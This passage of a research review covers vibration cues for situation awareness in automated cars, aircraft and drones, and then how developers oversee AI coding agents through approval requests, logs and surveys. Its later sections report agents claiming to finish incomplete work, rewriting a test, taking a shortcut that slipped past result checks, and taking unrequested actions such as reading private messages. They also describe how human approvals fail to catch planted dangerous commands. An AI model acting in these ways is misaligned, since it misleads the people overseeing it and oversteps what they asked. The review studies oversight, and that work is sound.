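Vibrations helped people name four of the five events, but made a clear difference in only five of the fifteen comparisons at individual levels of awareness. Pandey attributes the small number of clear differences to a lack of data. Every participant had to name every event, but the SAGAT questions came from a pool of 42, and some had fewer than ten answers in a condition. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the evidence for levels 2 and 3 is limited. Before correction for multiple comparisons, six of the 42 questions showed a difference at the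 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about two.

### Awareness or a remembered code?

Each vibration stood for exactly one event, so someone who recognised it and remembered its meaning could name the event without knowing anything else about the situation on the road.

People in the main experiment named about as many events as we would expect if they simply decoded the vibrations. In the earlier test that Pandey used to choose the vibrations, students wearing the same armband recognised these five 85.7% of the time. If people in the main experiment had relied only on the vibrations, they would have named 0.857 × 5 = 4.29 events. They named 4.33. The match is partly luck, since the students in the earlier test had seven vibrations to choose from and no second question to fall back on.

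The roadworks result fits this too. Students in the earlier test recognised the roadworks vibration only 64% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% for the other four. Some participants in the main experiment confused it with the animal vibration. Pandey knew about the confusion but did not redesign the vibrations, in order to finish before the flu season of the COVID-19 pandemic. Pandey concludes that people relied on the vibrations and did worse when they couldn't tell them apart. That seems right, and it suggests they learned little about roadworks in any other way.

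Decoding a signal can still make a driver more aware of the situation. A driver who learns from a cue that a traffic jam is ahead can infer from general knowledge of traffic jams that the car will slow down, just as they could from a written warning. But a cue with five possible meanings carries at most 2.3 bits, so it can't also convey how far away the jam is, which lane is moving or whether the car has detected the jam.

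The groups are harder to compare because they were questioned at different times. People with vibrations answered 20 seconds before the event and only five seconds after the vibration, so it was fresh in their memory. People without vibrations answered just before the car reacted, so they might have seen the event themselves, but only if they happened to look up at the right moment. It isn't obvious which advantage mattered more.

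The people who answered after the drive provide a partial check on the timing of the pauses, because both groups answered at the same point. Pandey found no significant sign that the advantage of vibrations depended on when the questions were asked, so the timing is unlikely to explain the whole result. However, questions at the end of a drive test memory more than present awareness, and a distinctive vibration for each event may have made the events easier to remember.

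A bigger concern is that the questions covered only the five events that the vibrations announced. Someone who looks at the road a quarter as often probably knows less about everything else on it. Likewise, a developer whose wristband had a signal for each of five kinds of problem might check the screen less often and miss problems of other kinds.

Pandey also points out that the experiment is not a strong test of multiple resource theory, because no group got the same information by sight or sound. A line of text at the top of the phone might have worked just as well. A group that felt the same plain buzz before every event would also have helped separate the benefit of the code from the benefit of a reminder to look up.

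### Rating awareness with the screens on and off

Wang and colleagues measured awareness with SART, so their results depend on how the 18 participants rated themselves. In each trial, a simulated car or drone travelled on its own for about ten seconds. A sound then announced a hazard, and up to three other vehicles closed in. The vest vibrated for one second for each approaching vehicle, at a spot on the back that matched the vehicle's direction. For drones, a vibration on the upper chest or abdomen also showed whether the other drone was coming from above or below.

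Participants pressed a key when they were ready, then told the experimenter how many vehicles were coming, from where, and in what order. They then rated their awareness and workload. Each person did 18 trials, three for each combination of vehicle and display. The table shows the average ratings.

| Vehicle and display | Overall awareness | Understanding | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens alone | 21.28 | 4.99 | 4.74 |
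| Car, vest alone | 23.69 | 5.27 | 4.64 |
| Car, vest and screens | 25.45 | 5.88 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens alone | 15.98 | 4.30 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest alone | 21.52 | 4.95 | 5.53 |
| Drone, vest and screens | 21.52 | 5.09 | 5.79 |

The vest raised overall awareness ratings without raising workload. But when the results for cars and drones were combined, understanding was significantly higher only when people had both the vest and the screens. With the vest alone, understanding was about half a standard deviation higher. That difference was not significant, but a larger experiment might confirm it.

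If people with only the vest did not clearly understand more, why did their overall awareness go up? The SART formula helps to answer this. The questionnaire had three items on understanding, four on the supply of attention and three on demand. For cars, the change from screens alone to vest alone works out as follows:

1. Understanding rose by 0.28 per item, which adds 3 × 0.28 = 0.84.
2. Supply rose by 0.06 per item, which adds 4 × 0.06 = 0.24.
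3. Demand fell by 0.44 per item, which adds 3 × 0.44 = 1.32.
4. The total gain is 2.40, and the fall in demand accounts for 55% of it.

The next table gives the same calculation for all four comparisons with screens alone.

| Vehicle and display | From understanding | From supply | From lower demand | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, vest alone | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 2.40 |
| Car, vest and screens | 2.67 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 4.15 |
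| Drone, vest alone | 1.95 | 0.32 | 3.27 | 5.54 |
| Drone, vest and screens | 2.37 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 5.51 |

With the vest alone, more than half of the gain in score came from people rating the situation as less demanding. The demand items ask how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. People facing dark screens could hardly see how complicated the traffic had become, so part of the gain may reflect having less to look at. The differences in demand were not statistically significant on their own, so the exact shares are uncertain.

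The result for both displays together is more encouraging, because understanding contributed most to the gain. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could check the vibrations against the camera views. The vibrations may also have indicated which view to look at first.

Wang and colleagues had participants report the position of every approaching vehicle but give no accuracy scores, so it is still unclear whether the participants were right. Someone who confidently put all three vehicles in the wrong place would still count as highly aware. The sound at the start of each hazard also meant the vest never had to get anyone's attention. Before the trials, the experimenter practised the vibrations with each participant until the participant felt confident, but did not require any particular score.

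### Telling passengers about the next turn

The vibrations in these two experiments gave people information about the surroundings. Another group of researchers used vibration to tell people what the automated car was about to do, which is part of the system state.

Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues (2020), in *Gaining Situation Awareness through a Vibrotactile Display to Mitigate Motion Sickness*, drove 20 passengers around a university's grounds in a car that seemed to drive itself. A partition hid the driver, the windows were opaque, and the passengers watched a travel video. The ten-minute route had 18 corners. Everyone took the ride twice, at least three days apart. On one ride, motors on the left or right forearm began to pulse three seconds before each corner to show which way the car would turn.

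On the ride with vibrations, passengers also pressed a button to indicate the direction of each turn. They got two of the 360 turns wrong. They did far better than the drivers who had to change lanes according to a vibrating seat, but telling one arm from the other is easier than telling one side of a seat from the other, and the passengers didn't have to steer.

The median SART score rose from 2.38 to 4.50, and 18 of the 20 passengers rated their awareness higher with vibrations. The score's components changed much as they did with the vest alone. Median demand fell from 4.17 to 2.33, while understanding rose only from 3.37 to 3.73, which was not significant. Yusof and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small rise in understanding. The vibration indicated the direction of a turn but not exactly when it would come or how sharp it would be, and people may be unable to rate their own awareness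 if they don't know what they ought to know.

The comparison also favored vibration. Passengers who couldn't see out had no other way to predict a turn, so any reliable signal should have helped. Having to press the button after every vibration may also have helped, by keeping passengers from ignoring it. Yusof and colleagues had hoped that knowing about the turns would reduce motion sickness, but overall it did not do so significantly.

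In a later experiment by the same group, participants read instead of watching a video, which is closer to what a busy supervisor does. Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues (2022), in *Reading During Fully Automated Driving*, drove 18 people on real roads and used either a visual or a haptic display to tell them about the vehicle's upcoming movements. The displays significantly improved situation awareness but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not reduce mental workload.

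The improvement with a visual display suggests that vibration was not essential. In *The effect of peripheral visual feedforward system in enhancing situation awareness*, Karjanto, Yusof and colleagues likewise found that lights at the edge of a passenger's vision could raise awareness without changing workload. The benefit seems to have come from getting the information at all, in a form that people could take in without stopping what they were doing. Touch has a practical advantage for someone who may be looking anywhere, because the designer does not have to guess where to put a light.

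### Telling pilots and drone operators about the automation

An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilot, for example from climbing to holding an altitude. Pilots often miss these changes because they appear on a display while the pilots are looking elsewhere. *Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) tested whether a vibration on the wrist would help.

Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* describes a flight simulator experiment in which three groups of pilots received visual cues, wrist vibrations, or both when the automation changed. Pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with vibrations noticed nearly all of them. The groups with vibrations also responded about one second sooner to most events. For one event, they responded in about two seconds, compared with five for pilots with only visual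 cues.

This experiment is the most relevant to a supervisor because the vibration signalled something the automation had done while the pilots were occupied with a demanding task. It also measured directly what the pilots noticed, rather than asking them to rate their own awareness. However, the vibration acted as an alert, since the pilots were supposed to respond to it. Noticing a mode change is also only level 1 awareness. A pilot who knows that the autopilot has switched modes may still not know why, or what the aircraft will do next.

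In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) came closer to a true status cue by studying continuous haptic displays for people supervising several drones at once. With a continuous signal, an operator could feel a problem growing before it became serious enough to set off an alarm. But the experiment was a pilot study, and Donmez and colleagues regard its findings as preliminary. They also call for a direct comparison with sound, which can also be continuous.

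### Do higher scores mean better performance?

Supervisors need situation awareness so they can step in when something goes wrong. Pandey's simulator could only play recordings, so the thesis doesn't show whether the people who answered more questions correctly would also have driven better. The participants in the other car and vest experiments did not have to take over either.

Bakdash and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis examined how well situation awareness predicts performance, using 678 effects from 77 papers. Wang and colleagues cite it as a reason to examine the components of awareness separately instead of relying on an overall score. This matters here because the vest alone did best on the overall score.

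An improvement in awareness can lead to a much smaller improvement in performance. Pandey's vibrations improved people's answers by about 0.68 standard deviations. Suppose that awareness scores correlate with driving performance at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the correlation exists entirely because better awareness improves driving. We would then expect driving to improve by 0.3 × 0.68, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The average driver with vibrations would do better than about 58% of drivers without them, which is a modest gain for something people have to learn and wear.

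The link could be stronger or weaker than this, depending on the task. Knowing that a road is closed helps a driver choose another route, but barely affects how quickly the driver can grab the wheel. Drivers can also sometimes perform well without much awareness, as when they could avoid every stationary car by moving left.

To settle whether status cues help, researchers would have to measure both awareness and choice of manoeuvre in the same drivers. They could give some drivers cues during a long automated drive, ask all the drivers about the situation at random moments, and occasionally hand back control with no warning beyond the take-over request. If the drivers with cues knew more and chose better manoeuvres, that would show the cues had helped.

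### Which levels of awareness improved

The evidence is strongest for level 1. Pilots noticed more changes in their automation when a vibration on the wrist alerted them, and passengers could nearly always tell which way the car was about to turn. Neither result relies on participants' ratings of their own awareness.

For level 2, vibration seems to help most when people can also see what it refers to. Wang and colleagues' participants reported better understanding with the vest and screens together, but neither the vest alone nor the forearm vibrations produced a significant gain. Using SAGAT questions, however, Pandey found that participants understood the traffic jam and the animal better without looking much, so vibration alone may sometimes be enough if people have learned the code well.

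Level 3 has the least support. Pandey found a clear improvement for only one event, the closed road. Passengers in Yusof and colleagues' study could anticipate turns, but only because each vibration directly signalled what would happen next. Designers can provide such signals when the automation has already planned its next action, as a car has three seconds before a corner. None of these experiments tested whether vibration can help people anticipate a failure that the automation has not predicted.

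## Vibration alerts in everyday use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours, and the participants had no way to turn the vibration off. A car owner lives with an alert for years and can often disable it. Over that time, an alert can go unanswered for three reasons:

- The person didn't feel it.
- The person felt it and ignored it.
- The person had switched it off.

The remedies differ. A stronger vibration, for example, would mainly help someone who didn't feel the alert.

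### Which warnings drivers switch off

Researchers from the University of Michigan and General Motors followed 1,958 owners of three 2013 car models for about a year (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016, *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*). The owners' cars sent in data on two kinds of warning. A lane departure warning goes off when the car drifts over a lane marking and the driver has not signalled. A forward collision alert goes off when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead.

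Owners of the two Cadillac models could choose a vibrating seat or beeps for both warnings, and they used the seat for about 90% of their driving. The third model, the Chevrolet Equinox, had only beeps. The table shows how much of the time drivers had each warning switched off. It gives ranges because the study's summary and detailed results differ slightly.

| Warning | Off with vibrating seat | Off with beeps |
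|---|---|---|
| Lane departure | 36–38% | 68–71% |
| Forward collision | 2.5–6% | 16–17% |

Flannagan and colleagues conclude that the vibrating seat makes drivers more willing to accept the warnings. They are probably right, but most of the drivers who got beeps drove Chevrolets rather than Cadillacs, and the two brands' buyers may differ.

In the researchers' statistical model, which accounted for driving habits, having a car with the vibrating seat roughly halved the odds of switching lane warnings off, and mainly using the seat roughly halved them again. Together, these effects would cut the odds to a quarter, which matches the raw figures, since 71% off means odds of 2.4 and 38% off means odds of 0.6. So perhaps half of the effect is linked to the type of car and half to using the seat. Even the half linked to using the seat is uncertain, because the few Cadillac drivers who preferred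 beeps had chosen them.

Much of the difference took months to appear. When the cars were new, drivers had lane warnings turned off on about 38% of trips in the Equinox, 32% in the Cadillac XTS and 20% in the Cadillac SRX. After 10,850 miles, or about a year of driving, the figures were 78%, 40% and 38%. An afternoon-long experiment would have found only a small difference between the Equinox and the XTS.

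Whether drivers kept a warning on depended even more on its purpose than on whether it beeped or vibrated. They were more likely to keep collision alerts that beeped than lane warnings that vibrated, and one likely reason is that lane warnings were much more frequent. With the warnings on, the median car had 37.4 lane warnings per 100 miles but only 1.1 alerts of an imminent collision at the earliest timing setting. Many lane warnings were also redundant. About a fifth of those in newer cars came from apparent lane changes without a turn signal, when the driver presumably knew that the car was crossing the line.

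Drivers with the vibrating seat also accepted earlier collision alerts. They used the earliest of three timing settings 72% of the time, compared with 49% for Equinox drivers. The earliest setting gives drivers more time but produces about twice as many alerts as the latest. If people tolerate vibration better than beeps, designers may be able to warn them sooner.

### Lane warnings in other makes of car

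The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that car insurers support, checked the settings of cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that 51% of 983 cars from nine manufacturers had their lane systems on. Among warning systems, 54% of those that vibrated were on, compared with 46% of those that beeped.

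This gap of 8 percentage points is much smaller than the more than 30 points in the General Motors study. The IIHS comparison covers more manufacturers, so it is probably a better guide to the general effect of vibration, although the cars also differed in other ways, such as how easily drivers could turn the system off. Most cars had a button for it, but drivers of the Volvo XC90 had to go through several menu steps, and 86% of those cars had the system on. Some owners may have liked the system, and others may never have found the setting.

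By 2023, far more drivers were leaving lane systems on. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, found them on in 87% of 2,384 cars from six manufacturers. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom attributes much of the increase to the growing use of vibration. Cox and colleagues point instead to systems that steer the car back into its lane as well as warning the driver, and to other design changes. Use was higher for systems that steer and for those that drivers control through a menu. Most of the manufacturers used steering-wheel vibration, while Hyundai and Kia relied mainly on sound, so the effect of the alert type is hard to separate from that of the make of car.

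### Ratings and behaviour

Drivers also rate vibration favourably. Bazilinskyy, Eriksson and colleagues (2017) summarised their surveys and simulator experiments in *Usefulness and satisfaction of take-over requests for highly automated driving*. People gave seat vibration relatively high ratings for both usefulness and satisfaction. They considered beeps useful but not satisfying, and lights alone neither useful nor satisfying.

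The result for beeps may help explain why so many Equinox drivers turned off their lane warnings. A driver can believe a warning prevents crashes and still not want to hear it every few miles. But the ratings are for take-over requests that people had only imagined or briefly experienced, so they can't show whether drivers would still be satisfied with a vibrating seat after a year.

People are also poor at predicting which alerts they will tolerate. Cox and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 60% of drivers were open to keeping a speeding warning sound on. Of the cars they checked that had such a sound, only 14% had it turned on. The two groups were different people, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on designs based only on ratings. A developer who likes a vibrating wristband on the first day may have stopped wearing it by the third month.

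### Do drivers stop responding?

Habituation means responding less to a signal after repeated exposure to it. It can happen even when a person feels every vibration clearly, unlike the skin's adaptation to a steady buzz. Flannagan and colleagues looked for habituation by recording whether drivers braked within three seconds of a collision alert, counting only alerts that came while the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

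| What the vehicle ahead was doing | Share of all collision alerts | Drivers who did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 19% | 19% |
| Stopped | 0.4% | 24% |
| Keeping a steady speed or accelerating | 31% | 54% |
| Coming the other way (a false alarm) | 2% | 66% |
| No longer ahead four seconds later | 47% | 81% |

Weighting the last column by the shares suggests that drivers didn't brake after about 60% of alerts. Few of these cases can be explained by drivers not feeling the alert, because the figure would then be about the same whatever the other vehicle was doing. Braking was probably unnecessary in most of them. The 19% for a slowing vehicle is closer to a true rate of missed alerts, but some of those drivers may have felt the alert and slowed enough by easing off the accelerator.

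Drivers were also watching the road, so many who braked would have done so without an alert. The cars recorded when an alert would have come even if the driver had switched alerts off, and these drivers braked only 0.11 seconds later than those who used the earliest setting. At 70 mph, a car travels about 3.4 metres in that time, which could sometimes prevent a crash. The alert would matter much more to someone reading e-mail in a Level 3 car.

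Drivers showed no sign of responding more slowly as the months passed. Mileage did not significantly affect how soon they braked, and drivers who often failed to brake in the first two months were not significantly slower in later months. The choice between seat vibration and beeps did not significantly affect whether drivers braked or, when the vehicle ahead was slowing or stopped, how soon they braked. The result for how soon they braked agrees with the simulator comparison in Munich.

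This is encouraging, but the drivers most annoyed by the alerts had probably turned them off, so much of the analysis excluded those drivers. Collision alerts were also rare. Habituation would be more likely with lane warnings, but the researchers did not report how drivers' responses to them changed. They did find that lane warnings became more frequent as the cars aged, so the warnings evidently did not train drivers to stay in their lanes or use their signals.

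The results of a smaller field test are consistent with this. *Long-Term Driver Adaptation to a Forward Collision Warning System with Automatic Braking* (Nodine, 2016) reports on 38 drivers under 30 who used Cadillacs over a year. The seat vibrated by default, but drivers could choose sound instead. Nodine estimates that near-crashes fell from 2.4 in the first month to 0.8 in the last. However, the test had no comparison group without the system, and the system could also brake by itself. Nodine could not explain the fall and suggests that drivers may have been getting used to an unfamiliar car.

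### Take-over requests in hands-free cars

General Motors also sells Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads. Nearly 750,000 cars have it, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today* (2026). A camera monitors the driver's face. If the driver looks away for too long, lights on the steering wheel flash green, and if that doesn't work, they flash red as part of a take-over request. According to GM's *How hands-free driving tech is shaping safer driving habits*, the car vibrates the seat or sounds chimes when a driver keeps looking away.

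LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues' *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data* used data collected from 2,642 Cadillacs over 14 months. While Super Cruise was on, drivers received a take-over request every 8.8 minutes on average. Most came because the system had reached a limit, such as the end of a mapped road, and about a quarter came because the driver had not responded to a reminder to pay attention.

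Drivers took about 2.7 seconds to start steering after a reminder, a system limit or a fault, and about 1.7 seconds when they had prompted the request themselves, for instance by steering onto an exit ramp. These times are approximate because the cars recorded changes only once a second. Still, ordinary owners who were supposed to be watching the road apparently took longer than the 1.14 seconds Liang and colleagues calculated from manufacturers' records.

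A second study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covered 5,829 newer vehicles for ten months and recorded 248,883 take-over requests. In 2.1% of cases, the driver did not take control promptly enough and the system escalated further. In 19 cases, the vehicle stopped in its lane.

Failures that are rare per request can still affect many drivers. If 2.1% of requests escalate, each independently, a driver who receives 33 requests has about an even chance of at least one escalation. In the first study, 32% of the cars that used Super Cruise had at least one escalation that locked the driver out of the system until they restarted the car.

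Neither study separates the effect of the vibrating seat from that of the lights and sounds, so these figures don't show how many drivers would have missed a vibration on its own.

### Finding out why an alert failed

In the first Super Cruise study, six cars stopped in their lanes, two of them after travelling at more than 60 mph. LeBlanc and colleagues could not determine why. The drivers may have been asleep, ill or distracted, may have taken the wheel without the system detecting it, or may have let the car stop to see what it would do. In 2026, GM issued a software update for the 2025 Cadillac Lyriq intended partly to reduce unnecessary escalation calls, so some apparent failures to respond may be system errors.

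Drivers who are ill or asleep may not respond to any type of signal. IIHS researchers examined 631 crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane and found that 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. The car needs another way to handle these cases, such as stopping safely.

How often people switch alerts off is easier to measure, and it can matter more than a modest difference in how well they notice a signal. Suppose that drivers respond to 95% of beeps and 90% of vibrations when the warnings are on. With the lane warnings off 71% of the time for beeps and 38% for the vibrating seat, drivers would respond to 0.29 × 0.95 = 28% of potential warnings with beeps and 0.62 × 0.90 = 56% with vibration. With the smaller gap in use that IIHS observed, the figures would be 44% and 49%. The response rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that vibration causes the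 whole difference in use.

For a developer's wristband, a designer could separate the causes of an unanswered alert by recording whether the vibration was on, whether the developer tapped the band to acknowledge the alert, and whether they then opened the agent's window. If the developer tapped the band but didn't open the window, that would suggest they felt the alert and decided to ignore it. The absence of a tap would be ambiguous, because the developer might have missed the vibration, taken the band off or not bothered to tap. The designer could resolve some of these cases by having the band detect whether someone is wearing it, and others by occasionally asking the developer soon after an alert whether they felt it.

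## How people supervise AI agents at present

People who supervise AI agents can turn off requests for their approval, much as car owners can switch off a lane warning that annoys them. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. The developer could approve the action, refuse it, or turn the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people get too many requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

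It is hard to measure how closely people supervise agents. A company's usage logs record what users clicked, but not whether they read the request first. Researchers can ask about that in surveys and interviews, but people may remember being more careful than they were. In an experiment, researchers can plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it, but the participants usually have nothing of their own at stake.

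### What the usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code and other software that uses Anthropic's models. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

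Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions could also increase without anyone watching more closely, because a developer who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing the request. Once the requests are off, the developer can only stop it by interrupting. The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. They had all signed up since September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by February meant averaging about five a day.

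The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a developer to wait through. But the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes in late September. During turns that long, the developer will probably be doing something else, so a good alert would matter more.

People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks. In software that customers built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

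Claude Code often stops on its own, without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The researchers used Claude to classify the reasons. About 35% of its stops were to offer the developer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for a missing password or other access, and 11% to get approval for an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

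So even if a vibration alerts the supervisor quickly, many of these stops need an answer from someone who knows the project well enough to choose between approaches.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of sessions started with the requests bypassed altogether. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 of them.

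The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. We would expect people to reject more plans than commands, because a plan is partly a matter of taste. But plans also come up less often and give the developer something to think about. This fits the earlier suggestion that supervisors stay involved when they have a real decision to make.

### What developers say they check

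Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

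Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an action can do harm that doesn't show in the code. An agent might delete a customer's records while building a working login page. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved them without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

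Skipping a close review is sometimes reasonable, for instance when an agent repeatedly asks to run the same harmless test. More worryingly, knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, though a survey can't establish why.

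For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

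However, people pay more attention to some requests than to others. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it does not help with dangerous requests that look routine.

Wu and colleagues also asked when developers wanted an agent to check in with them. The most relevant answers for someone designing an alert were:

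- Before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%).
- When its instructions are ambiguous (57%).
- When it uses more time or computing than expected. Developers who had interrupted agents for this reason were much more likely to want such a check-in than those who had not (63% compared with 20%).

A program can easily measure elapsed time, but an agent will find it much harder to recognise that it has misunderstood an instruction. Developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. An agent that asks for help only before risky commands would therefore leave developers to find many of the problems themselves.

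Most of the developers (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The three activities most often rated this way were understanding code written by an agent or another person (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions and agents (58%), and not knowing whether the work was correct and complete (57%). In addition, 41% said agents often failed silently, claiming to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

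A status cue seems well suited to only one of the three most demanding activities. A vibration might help someone track which agent has changed something, but it can't help much with understanding unfamiliar code, and a pulse that mistakenly signals that an agent has finished would make the uncertainty worse.

These answers depend on how well people know their own habits. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the people in the longer interviews described partial understanding or none. Wu and colleagues removed many of their 583 submissions because they looked careless, duplicated or fraudulent, and may have lost some honest answers as a result.

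### Watching an agent or checking its work later

To find out how developers supervise agents from start to finish, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- Control in advance, such as listing files that the agent must never delete.
- Planning with the agent, which often included splitting a large job into small ones.
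- Monitoring the agent while it works.
- Reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely monitored an agent as it worked. Most never sought out its reasoning, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks made this possible, because the agent finished quickly and the developer could then check the result.

Some developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation, instead of watching closely. Run time is a very simple status cue, and a wristband could report it with a single pulse. But it would not have helped with the login page, because the agent could have rewritten the test in seconds.

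The surveys give a different impression of monitoring from the interviews. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said that they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. The surveys and interviews could both be accurate if people check on agents only now and then. Even the experienced users in Anthropic's logs interrupted only about one turn in eleven. Dhanorkar and colleagues also interviewed only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, and did so a year before the surveys.

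Checking agents' work afterwards is also difficult because the record can be long. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes five agents that worked together to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, so tracing how they reached the answer would have meant reading a text as long as a research paper.

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under set conditions and examines their results and records afterwards, rather than watching them continuously. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those speeds across the group.

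The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the researchers' accepted range. They discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Neither an alert based on the result nor a status cue showing whether the agent had passed its checks would have signaled the mistake.

The lead researcher had a quicker way to check a different task, in which agents had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plotted their positions over time and looked at whether the two lines alternated. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check takes only a glance and relies on the data rather than the agent's own account of its work, and both properties would be useful in a status cue.

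Even so, the plot may not reveal every error. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one. If an agent confuses the two, every label can shift by one video frame while the lines still look right. These researchers also study agents professionally, so they probably find more mistakes than a developer with a deadline would.

### How many people catch a bad request?

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

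Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline within sessions looks like habituation, though part of it could be because people who click quickly get through more requests.

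In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people supervise agents better when they can set rules in advance. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of e-mail, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

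The first group had to approve every action. In the second, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead | Average time spent |
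|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, which referred some actions to the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 60% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules let the most unrequested actions through, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This postponed the decision until the agent acted, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. The difference from the group that had to approve every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the group with the model was not after correction for multiple tests. Yan also added people to the group with rules after the initial random assignment.

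In the group with the model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant, so in one sense it alerted them at the right moments. Participants still approved 46% of those actions. Even a well-timed alert can't prevent a mistake if the person responds promptly but approves the action.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that had to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. People were evidently judging whether an action seemed useful or harmful, as well as whether they had asked for it. But 35% let the agent read private messages, although no real person's messages were at risk. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably, even though the groups let through very different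 numbers of actions.

A person can read an agent's request for permission carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the total amounts from some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file's name is harmless, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

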